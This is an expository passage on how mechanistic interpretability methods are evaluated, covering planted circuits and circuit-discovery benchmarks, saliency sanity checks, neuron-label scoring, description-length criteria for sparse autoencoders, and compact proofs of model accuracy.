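For circuits, the known answer is a program built into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer usually contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. *Tracr* introduced a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP directly into transformer weights. Anyone who has the program knows which component carries out which step.

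Compiled transformers are unusual, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no component helps to represent several things at once. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used this regularity to train a second model, a decompiler, on pairs of compiled weights and programs. Given new weights, it reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the original. These results are impressive, but the decompiler learned the patterns in weights produced by one compiler, which differ from those produced by training.

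Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train a network to contain a chosen circuit. They take a compiled transformer, create a new one with more attention heads, and assign each component of the circuit to a component of the new network. The remaining components are meant to do nothing. Training then reduces three errors:

- Interchange error: run the interchange test on a circuit component, with the compiled transformer as the algorithm, and measure how far the two outputs differ.
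- Strictness error: swap the activation of a component outside the circuit, and check that the output is still correct for the original input.
- Behaviour error: run the network without any swap, and compare its output with the correct one.

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness error because networks trained without it could pass the interchange test while components outside the circuit still affected the output. They trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on a separate set of inputs. The collection contains 86 networks, and their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

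The planted circuit is open to doubt. Replacing the activations of components outside it with their averages had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes mattered. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. More than one explanation could also pass the interchange test.

They used 16 of the networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, disabling one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and a variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients as Integrated Gradients does. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and another version learns which connections to keep. They scored each method by the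 area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one.

ACDC and EAP-IG did best, and ordinary EAP did poorly. ACDC clearly beat the component version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result would be higher than a randomly chosen result from subnetwork probing about 74 per cent of the time. There was no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but 16 small networks might not be enough to reveal a difference.

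*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports both missed and false connections for methods tested on these networks. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true connections per network and added 0.54 false ones. A new method, CircuitLasso, missed 1.90 and added 0.44. Someone who minds false connections much more than missing ones would therefore prefer CircuitLasso, even though the true connections are known.

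### Whether the ranking holds for trained models

*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares some of the same methods on GPT-2 Small, which nobody trained to contain a chosen circuit. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence with two names, as in the Juana and Kristi example. Researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. EAP and EAP-IG each found 60 per cent of the attention heads in that circuit, and ACDC found 13 per cent. When everything outside the discovered circuit was set to zero, EAP's circuit scored 0.88 for preserving the behaviour, EAP-IG's scored 0.70 and ACDC's scored 0.04.

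*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds the opposite on other trained models. On the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to do comparably well.

ACDC and EAP-IG roughly tied on InterpBench's planted circuits but were far apart on trained models, where each did better in one comparison. Neither result is conclusive. The GPT-2 comparison was a single run on one task, and the circuit found by hand is an imperfect reference, since Gupta and colleagues found that some heads outside it affect the output more than some inside it. But a researcher who chose between the methods by their InterpBench results would have had no reason to expect either gap.

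### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

Some tests don't need a known answer because they make a change that ought to affect an explanation and check whether it does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two that became standard for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. For example, if an explanation of a diagnosis stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

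Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were random, but the correlation between the maps fell to about zero when the comparison included positive and negative signs.

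Later work weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of random noise do extremely well on the usual test, because its similarity index depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is zero for independent noise. They also showed that a network with random upper layers still responds to many of the same parts of an image, because its lower layers have not changed. A faithful explanation should therefore stay partly the same, but the test would penalise it for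 that.

These checks are therefore safer for raising doubts about a method than for ranking the methods that pass. The same applies to the labels that scored well for sparse autoencoders on random networks.

### Testing the scores

A known answer can also show that a score is bad. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits from InterpBench's networks to test whether a score ever ranks the worse circuit higher. Chanin trained autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features to see whether standard scores rise when an autoencoder recovers more of those features.

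*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies this idea to the labels that people or language models give to neurons. It shows that 18 apparently different scores all compare how active the neuron is on each input with whether that input fits the label. In the paper's example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

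| Label | Recall: active pictures that fit the label | Precision: fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Only "pet" has the highest overlap, which is the number of pictures that meet both conditions divided by the number that meet at least one.

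Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with a correct label and randomly removes half of the inputs it covers. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many. A scoring method passes if its score falls noticeably in both tests for more than 90 per cent of neurons, both real and simulated. Only five of the 18 methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

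Recall failed the extra-labels test completely. This is a serious problem, because showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether those inputs fit the label measures recall. The score that OpenAI's researchers used for GPT-2 also failed. They calculated a correlation on a sample in which half the texts were among those that activated the neuron most. The same correlation passed on an ordinary random sample.

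Most failures occur because neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 inputs out of 100,000, and a label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label is still correct for 99.99 per cent of the inputs, so accuracy barely falls, while overlap drops from 1 to 0.5.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score was higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones, with 1 as the best result. Correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, overlap 0.81 and recall 0.67. Precision got 0.80, although it had failed the missing-labels test. A flawed score can do well if an experiment leaves out the kind of wrong label it confuses with the right one.

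Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the tests isn't sufficient either. Cosine similarity passed, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activity. The tests also assume that a label should describe which inputs activate a neuron, so a researcher who wants to know how the neuron affects the model's output needs a different kind of score.

### When failure on an easy case counts

Gupta and colleagues admit that their networks are tiny and each performs only one task. They defend the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results in a large language model. Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that artificial birds are a useful test as long as explanation methods still struggle with them.

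This is a good argument if the planted model is easier for the method, but it may not be. EAP did poorly on InterpBench and well on GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfection, and this could have hurt EAP, which relies on gradients. KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on time series may also be a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it treated every point in the series as an independent feature and because they used a small reference set to save computing time.

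A method's failure is stronger evidence against it when the planted model satisfies the method's assumptions, because real activations are unlikely to fit those assumptions better. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations that satisfied the assumptions of sparse autoencoders, but only the TopK type recovered nearly all the planted directions, and only when all the directions were equally common. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that Matching Pursuit, another type of sparse autoencoder, improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

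Some failures don't depend on any disputed definition of importance. The network ProtoPNet explains its decisions by matching a patch of the picture to a similar patch from a training picture. If it matches a bird's beak to a wing, the explanation is poor whichever part mattered most. When Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of these matches, only 510 involved the same part of the bird in both pictures, and about a quarter of the patches from the test pictures contained no bird part at all.

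Success is weaker evidence when the planted model suits the method this well. Gradient's score of 0.980 shows that it can predict the effect of a very small change to a smooth model, which is what a gradient is for. It doesn't show that Gradient would explain a lender's refusal.

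## Measuring an explanation by its length

Researchers can count the bits in an explanation of any network, whereas they can only plant the kinds of mechanism they know how to build into a network. A test that rewards short explanations also rules out the network's bare weights as an explanation, because they are accurate but far too long.

An explanation that captures a real regularity lets us write down the same facts in fewer bits. Suppose a network has answered yes or no to 1,000 inputs, so listing its answers takes 1,000 bits. Someone finds a 40-bit rule that gives the network's answer for all but ten inputs. We need about 10 bits to state the number of exceptions and 10 more to identify each one, so the rule and its exceptions take about 150 bits in total. By this measure, a 200-bit rule with no exceptions would be a worse explanation.

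The total is the two-part description length:

L(H) + L(D | H)

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen pioneered, is to choose the explanation H with the smallest total L(H) + L(D | H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation. L(D | H) is the number needed to write down whatever H leaves unexplained in the data D, and it measures how surprising the data would be if H were right. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) describes its goal as an objective criterion for choosing between competing models.

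There are very few short descriptions, which is a good reason to take such savings seriously. In any one language, fewer than one in 500 of the possible lists of 1,000 answers can be shortened by 10 bits or more. A saving of 850 bits is therefore almost certainly not luck, as long as nobody chose the language after seeing the answers.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the notation of *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),

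K(x) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = x }

where |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits and U is a universal language, meaning one that can express any computation. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. No algorithm can calculate K for every x, so in practice researchers use simpler codes.

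The definition depends on U, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter for U written in the language V. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in U gives a program in V, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives Lisp and Python as an example, and notes that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

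Two rival explanations of a network may not be long enough. Here are invented lengths, in bits, for the shortest versions of two explanations. The second language has B's main operation as a primitive, so B doesn't need to define it.

| Language | Explanation A | Explanation B | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 55 | A |
| Second | 45 | 30 | B |

Neither length changes by more than 25 bits, which is consistent with the theorem for *c* = 25. The theorem allows one length to grow by up to *c* while the other shrinks by up to *c*, so A is certain to stay ahead only if its lead is greater than 2*c*. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A's lead here is 15 bits, but if *c* were 300, it would need a lead of more than 600 bits to be certain of staying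 ahead.

The two algorithms for XOR show the same effect without invented numbers. Either-not-both uses four operations and one-alone uses five when both are written with AND, OR and NOT. In a language with a single operation for "*a* and not *b*", each uses three, so either-not-both is no longer shorter.

One can also build a language to favour a chosen explanation. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do this by copying an existing language and adding one very short program that runs the long program you want to favour. Similarly, if a score is built out of an explainer, that explainer gets the best score by definition. Counting the new language's definition towards the length would not make the measure neutral, because that definition must itself be written in some language, and someone who prefers the new language could ask for a definition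 of the old one in return.

More data can decide between two explanations if one fits better. If B leaves 0.1 bits more unexplained per input than A, then A gains a 1,000-bit advantage over 10,000 inputs, more than most changes of language could reverse. However, the conflicting circuits that Méloux and colleagues found all reproduced their network's behaviour on every input. More such data adds the same amount to each circuit's total, so the comparison still depends on the lengths of the explanations, where the choice of language matters most.

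The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary words. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds dug up after that date will be blue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler because English has a word for green. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", speakers would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

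### Choosing between sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. They were concerned that preferring fewer active features has no natural stopping point. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible text would need only one active feature at a time, but it would just be a list of texts.

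Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an autoencoder as a way to send a network's activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the feature directions once and then, for each activation, states which features are active and how strongly. With enough activations, the directions become a negligible share of the message, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out of its length. They also leave out the bits needed to correct the reconstruction error, and compare only autoencoders that keep this error within the same tolerance.

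If L₀ features out of D are active, and each activity takes B bits, the message takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because it takes log₂ D bits to identify each active feature. The table gives their comparison for GPT-2, with B = 7. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Description | Active features | Available features | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
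| The activations themselves | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| One feature for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure doesn't follow from the formula, which gives 2,006. When a reader of the online version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked about it, one of the authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999, the number of bits needed to identify the text, by 7. The author added that 1,999 would still be more than 1,405. That is true, but using 2,006 reverses the order of the other two descriptions.

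A bigger problem is that the autoencoder loses 7 per cent of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason. A full two-part code would also include the missing part. If the errors are distributed like the activations but on a smaller scale, sending an error to the same precision takes about 1.9 bits less than sending the original number. By this rough estimate, the total is about 5,300 bits, hardly better than sending the activations themselves. If we instead treat the missing part as noise that needs no description, the autoencoder's advantage depends on how much error we agree to ignore.

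To avoid this problem, they trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. Autoencoders with few features, many of them active at once, learned small fragments of digits, while those with many features and few active learned features that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because the formula contains nothing about strokes. But the experiment used one small dataset of images, not the activations of a language model, and the evidence that strokes are the right features is that they look sensible to people.

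### What the code assumes

Minimising description length can also discourage merged features, such as "red and round", that maximising sparsity encourages. Suppose 20 per cent of pictures show something red, 20 per cent show something round, and the two are independent. An autoencoder could have two features, "red" and "round", or three that never occur together: "red only", "round only" and "both". The three features are sparser, with 0.36 active on average instead of 0.4. But if each feature is coded separately, the three take 1.51 bits per picture and the two take 1.44, so the pair has the shorter description. If red and round still each appear in 20 per cent of pictures but appear together in 15 per cent, the three features take 1.18 bits and have the shorter description.

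Yet both sets of features carry the same information, and a code that took account of how often features occur together would give them equal lengths. The difference in length comes entirely from coding each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this rule because people need to be able to understand each feature without considering all the others. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns the readers of the explanation rather than the network.

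They relax the rule for hierarchies. Every bird is an animal, so a sender could first say whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, say whether "bird" is too. They argue that people can still follow such a hierarchy. The table shows the bits per input needed to say which features are active when 20 per cent of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds.

| Features | Each feature coded separately | "Bird" coded only if "animal" is active |
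|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.938 | – |
| "Animal" and "bird" | 1.191 | 0.922 |

"Bird" and "other animal" are the better features with separate coding, but "animal" and "bird" are slightly better with the hierarchical code. The invariance theorem doesn't apply here because it covers universal languages, and these codes are far more limited. The two codes for "animal" and "bird" differ by 0.27 bits on every input, or about 270,000 bits over a million inputs, so the difference grows with more data.

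### What later work made of the method

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object in *Sparse but Wrong* that description length cannot determine how many features should be active in an autoencoder of a given size. Comparing autoencoders by description length requires them all to have nearly the same reconstruction error, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider difficult to arrange in practice.

One of their experiments shows why the permitted error matters so much. They made artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five at a time. It learned mixtures of the true features and had a mean squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder with the correct features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88. The formula gives both descriptions the same length, so at that length the incorrect features describe the activations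 better. A stricter error tolerance would exclude both autoencoders and might favour the correct features with more of them active. The reader's question about which of two autoencoders is better raised a similar problem, since one could be better when few bits are available and the other when there are many. In the online discussion of *Interpretability as Compression*, an author expected this to happen when all features have the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

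Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are more favourable, though Ayonrinde also worked on the original method. They credit the method with avoiding unwanted feature splitting, giving a principled choice of dictionary size and making the explanation unique. The animal example suggests that any such uniqueness depends on the choice of code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one virtue among several, and they consider how best to measure it an open question in interpretability.

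Other researchers have applied description length to different kinds of explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides a network's weights into parts, called components, and tries to minimise the description length of the components used on each input. Its training penalises components that involve more layers or higher-rank matrices than necessary. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) proposes a penalty based on the largest activity of each feature and interprets that penalty as the description length of the model.

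In an efficient code, an item with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so choosing a penalty amounts to choosing which explanations to treat as probable. For example, the penalty on activity in an ordinary sparse autoencoder corresponds to a code in which strong activities take more bits. Researchers who minimise error plus a penalty can therefore usually claim to minimise description length in some language, whichever penalty they choose.

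### Whether a shared language is enough

A practical reply is that researchers only need to agree on one language and keep to it, just as people compare prices in a single currency. If researchers fix the language before anyone submits an explanation, nobody can add a convenient primitive afterwards, and anyone can check the count. A large saving would then be good evidence of a real regularity, for the reason given earlier. This is enough for many comparisons, such as showing that an explanation is much shorter than a list of the network's answers.

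Agreeing on a language prevents people from changing the rules later, but the language can still favour one explainer, even if nobody intended it to. A language based on straight directions needs two numbers to give a position on a circle, such as the circle of weekdays in some language models, while a language with angles needs one. The first language would favour sparse autoencoders, as a linear alignment map does.

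Choosing the language also means deciding what to assume the reader knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's description length relative to a background theory, so ideas already in the theory take fewer bits to mention. To a specialist, "attention head" is a single term, but a layperson would need a long definition. The two could agree about every fact and still disagree about which explanation is shorter. A sensible precaution is to measure length in several reasonable languages and treat a ranking as settled only if it stays the same.

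Perhaps the network's activations can determine the right vocabulary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the speaker has to describe a tree on its own as a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more efficient.

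Their theorem makes this precise for activations that are sums of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. It assumes that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart and that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths. Any dictionary that describes every activation exactly then needs at least K features for some activation, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions. Peng and colleagues also found that about 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with some 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder they tested, up to 131,072 features, which is evidence that the vocabulary is not arbitrary.

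But it doesn't remove the choice of language. The theorem counts active features rather than bits, and both the theorem and the autoencoders in the test assume straight directions from the start. The theorem also needs examples in which one feature appears without the other, such as a tree without a pavement. Goodman's case has no such examples, because every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue.

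## Using mathematical proof to compare explanations

Description length counts the bits in an explanation, but one can instead count the computation that the explanation saves. Someone who understands how a network operates should be able to show that it performs well without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) build a standard on this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number *b*, then measure how much computation it takes to check the proof and how close *b* comes to the true accuracy.

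Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a short mathematical argument that, for any weights θ,

C(θ) ≤ the accuracy of the network with weights θ

The explanation guides the design of the program. If the explanation is wrong, the inequality still holds, but the program returns a low number. A false explanation therefore cannot earn a high score the way a false description can when a reconstructor has learned to decode it. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the written argument is very short by comparison.

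### From an empty proof to brute force

Two proofs require no understanding of the network. The first proves the bound *b* = 0, which takes no computation because no network has an accuracy below 0 per cent. The second, a brute-force proof, runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. This amounts to using the network's own arithmetic as the explanation, which judging explanations by accuracy alone would not rule out.

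One can get a proof between the empty proof and brute force by running the network on only some of the inputs it gets right, as Gross explained to Filan in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. If the network is always right, running it on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50 per cent. On a graph of proven accuracy against compute, these proofs form a straight line from the empty proof to brute force. An explanation shows understanding if its proof lies above that line.

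Suppose a network answers all of its 1,000 possible inputs correctly, and someone notices that the inputs fall into groups of ten that the network processes in the same way. Testing one input from each group takes 100 runs. If proving that the network processes each group this way takes as much work as another 200 runs, the whole proof takes the equivalent of 300 runs and guarantees 100 per cent accuracy. Testing 300 inputs individually would guarantee only 30 per cent.

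### Proofs about finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained each transformer from a different random seed to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

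Using ordinary interpretability methods, they found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Neither the order of the numbers nor the direct path that bypasses the head matters much.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. These are brute force, one "cubic" strategy, and 100 variants of a strategy that takes less computation. The cubic proof relies on a theorem that if this type of transformer is correct on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on sequences that mix them. For example, the proof can cover 12, 7, 40, 25 by checking sequences made from 40, 25 and 12 and sequences made from 40, 25 and 7. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

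The sub-cubic proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, they can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Some also replace the table of attention scores with its largest component, a simple pattern in which the score depends only on size, and bound the effect of the remainder. The results table gives averages over the 151 networks, with amounts of computation rounded to the nearest power of 2.

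| Proof | Operations needed to check it | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified and remainder limited as cheaply as possible | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. The same amount of computation would be enough to run the network on about four sequences, which would prove an accuracy of 0.00002 per cent. The advantage grows with longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof still guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average, and took less than two minutes.

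There is also some evidence that the bound reflects faithfulness. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategy to different networks, which kept the proof length constant. The bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

The standard does not always show which explanation is better, however. The cubic proof guarantees higher accuracy than the sub-cubic one but takes 16 times as much computation. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much extra computation the higher guarantee is worth.

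### What the standard leaves out of account

Gross told Filan that the length of a proof includes the time needed to check it but not the time needed to find it. A proof therefore gets the same score whether it came from a year of study, an automatic search or a lucky guess. In this respect the standard is neutral between explainers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

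Comparing explanations by proof also avoids a weakness of description length. If a network always outputs the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a very short and perfectly accurate description, but as Gross pointed out in the interview, it doesn't explain how the network does this. A proof has to connect the description to the weights, so if an explanation covers only one layer, the others have to be handled by brute force or worst-case assumptions.

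Which explanation comes out best still depends on the claim to be proved. Gross and colleagues proved a claim about average accuracy when every sequence is equally likely. If we gave more weight to rare or dangerous inputs, a different explanation might lead to the best proof. The standard is also of little use for explaining a single decision. We can prove that the lender's model refuses a particular applicant by running it once, so neither occlusion nor Shapley values would shorten the proof.

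Whether one proof is shorter than another can also depend on how length is measured. Simplifying the attention scores makes part of the calculation grow more slowly as the network gets larger, but it did not reduce the number of operations for these small networks. The rules of the proof system can change a proof's length too, much as the choice of language changes a description's length.

The type of network affects which proofs are possible. The theorem behind the cubic proof applies to transformers with one layer and no MLP. Someone might understand a more complicated network equally well but have no such theorem. The bounds are therefore more reliable for comparing two explanations of the same network than for comparing explanations of different networks.

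### The dispute over group operations

Researchers were able to use the standard on a real disagreement about networks trained on group operations. The main example is the group S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network takes two rearrangements as input and has to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

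Chughtai and colleagues (2023) claimed that such a network represents the two rearrangements as matrices, multiplies them and looks for the rearrangement that matches the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed a different algorithm for the same kind of network, based on sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as all those that move object 2 to position 5. In their account, each neuron detects when the answer lies outside one of these sets and raises the scores of the answers outside it.

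Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices only rearrange a certain small set of vectors, which in the main case are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron's input weights give the positions of these vectors along one direction. Weights follow this pattern exactly when they have both the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one Stander and colleagues noticed. So each earlier account was partly right about individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

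The new account also explains a finding unrelated to proofs. Networks learn one representation of S₅ much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, so the common representation requires at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

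To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues constructed a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, work out a minimum for the correct answer's lead over every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Work out the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the reduction.

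If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by up to 7, the proof has to count the input as a failure, even if the real network answers correctly. Under Wu and colleagues' own explanation, symmetry makes the lead the same for every input, so a single run of the idealised network is enough for the second step.

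They trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared their own explanation with the coset explanation and brute force.

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |

The average bound of 50.4 per cent is misleading, because the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the others. Running the network on individual inputs for 0.75 seconds would prove a bound of about 34 per cent, so the new explanation did much better than this simple baseline on some networks and worse on others.

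Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that did not fit their explanation. In some, neurons that should have shared a direction did not. Others had no neurons for some pairs of vectors. The remaining 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. The proof revealed gaps that the earlier accounts would have missed, because all 100 networks had both properties those accounts describe.

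The test favoured a third explanation but did not rank the two original ones, because Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful bound from either. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation left the network's non-linear step as a black box. The coset explanation allows many possible weights, including some that would give wrong answers, so the bound had to hold even for the worst of them.

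The coset explanation's score may also partly depend on how its proof was written. Wu and colleagues wrote that proof themselves, although the explanation was their rivals'. They acknowledge that some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, because no formal rule determines how to translate an informal explanation into a proof. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0 is only weak evidence against it. The standard doesn't depend on how someone found an explanation, but an explanation can still score badly because nobody has yet written a good proof for it.

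Experiments that alter a network have the opposite weakness, because they can seem to support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues altered their networks' activations and found effects compatible with cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and found effects in the same direction.

### Structureless noise

A proof has to cover everything an explanation leaves out. In the networks that find the largest number, the main component of the attention scores was about 620 times as large as the next one. The rest, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, looked random and had little effect on the answers, but the proof still had to show that it could not make a difference.

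Suppose a network makes 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and their total is typically about 1, so a network whose correct answer leads by 5 would almost always be right. But someone who knows only the size of each error cannot prove this, because the total could be as large as 100 if all the signs were the same.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several parts of a network. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They developed ways to reduce this effect, but the accuracy they could prove still fell from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent when they used the check of the remainder that took the least computation.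 One can find the true error by multiplying the matrices, even in a large model. But if there are non-linear steps between them, Gross told Filan, there are so many combinations to consider that the work becomes comparable to running the network on every input.

Gross hopes to remove much of the noise by changing the networks. Further training could suppress small interactions that have no use. Other small interactions are side effects of circuits that do something important elsewhere, so training could not just set them to zero. For these, he suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular set means comparing every pair. If the network used directions chosen by a rule, a short argument might cover all the pairs.

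He said he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs in this way, but did not expect useful proofs about deployed models unless developers retrained them to be easier to interpret. Retraining might be worthwhile for a system whose mistakes have serious consequences. But it doesn't help someone choose between explanations of the original network, because the proof would be about the retrained network.

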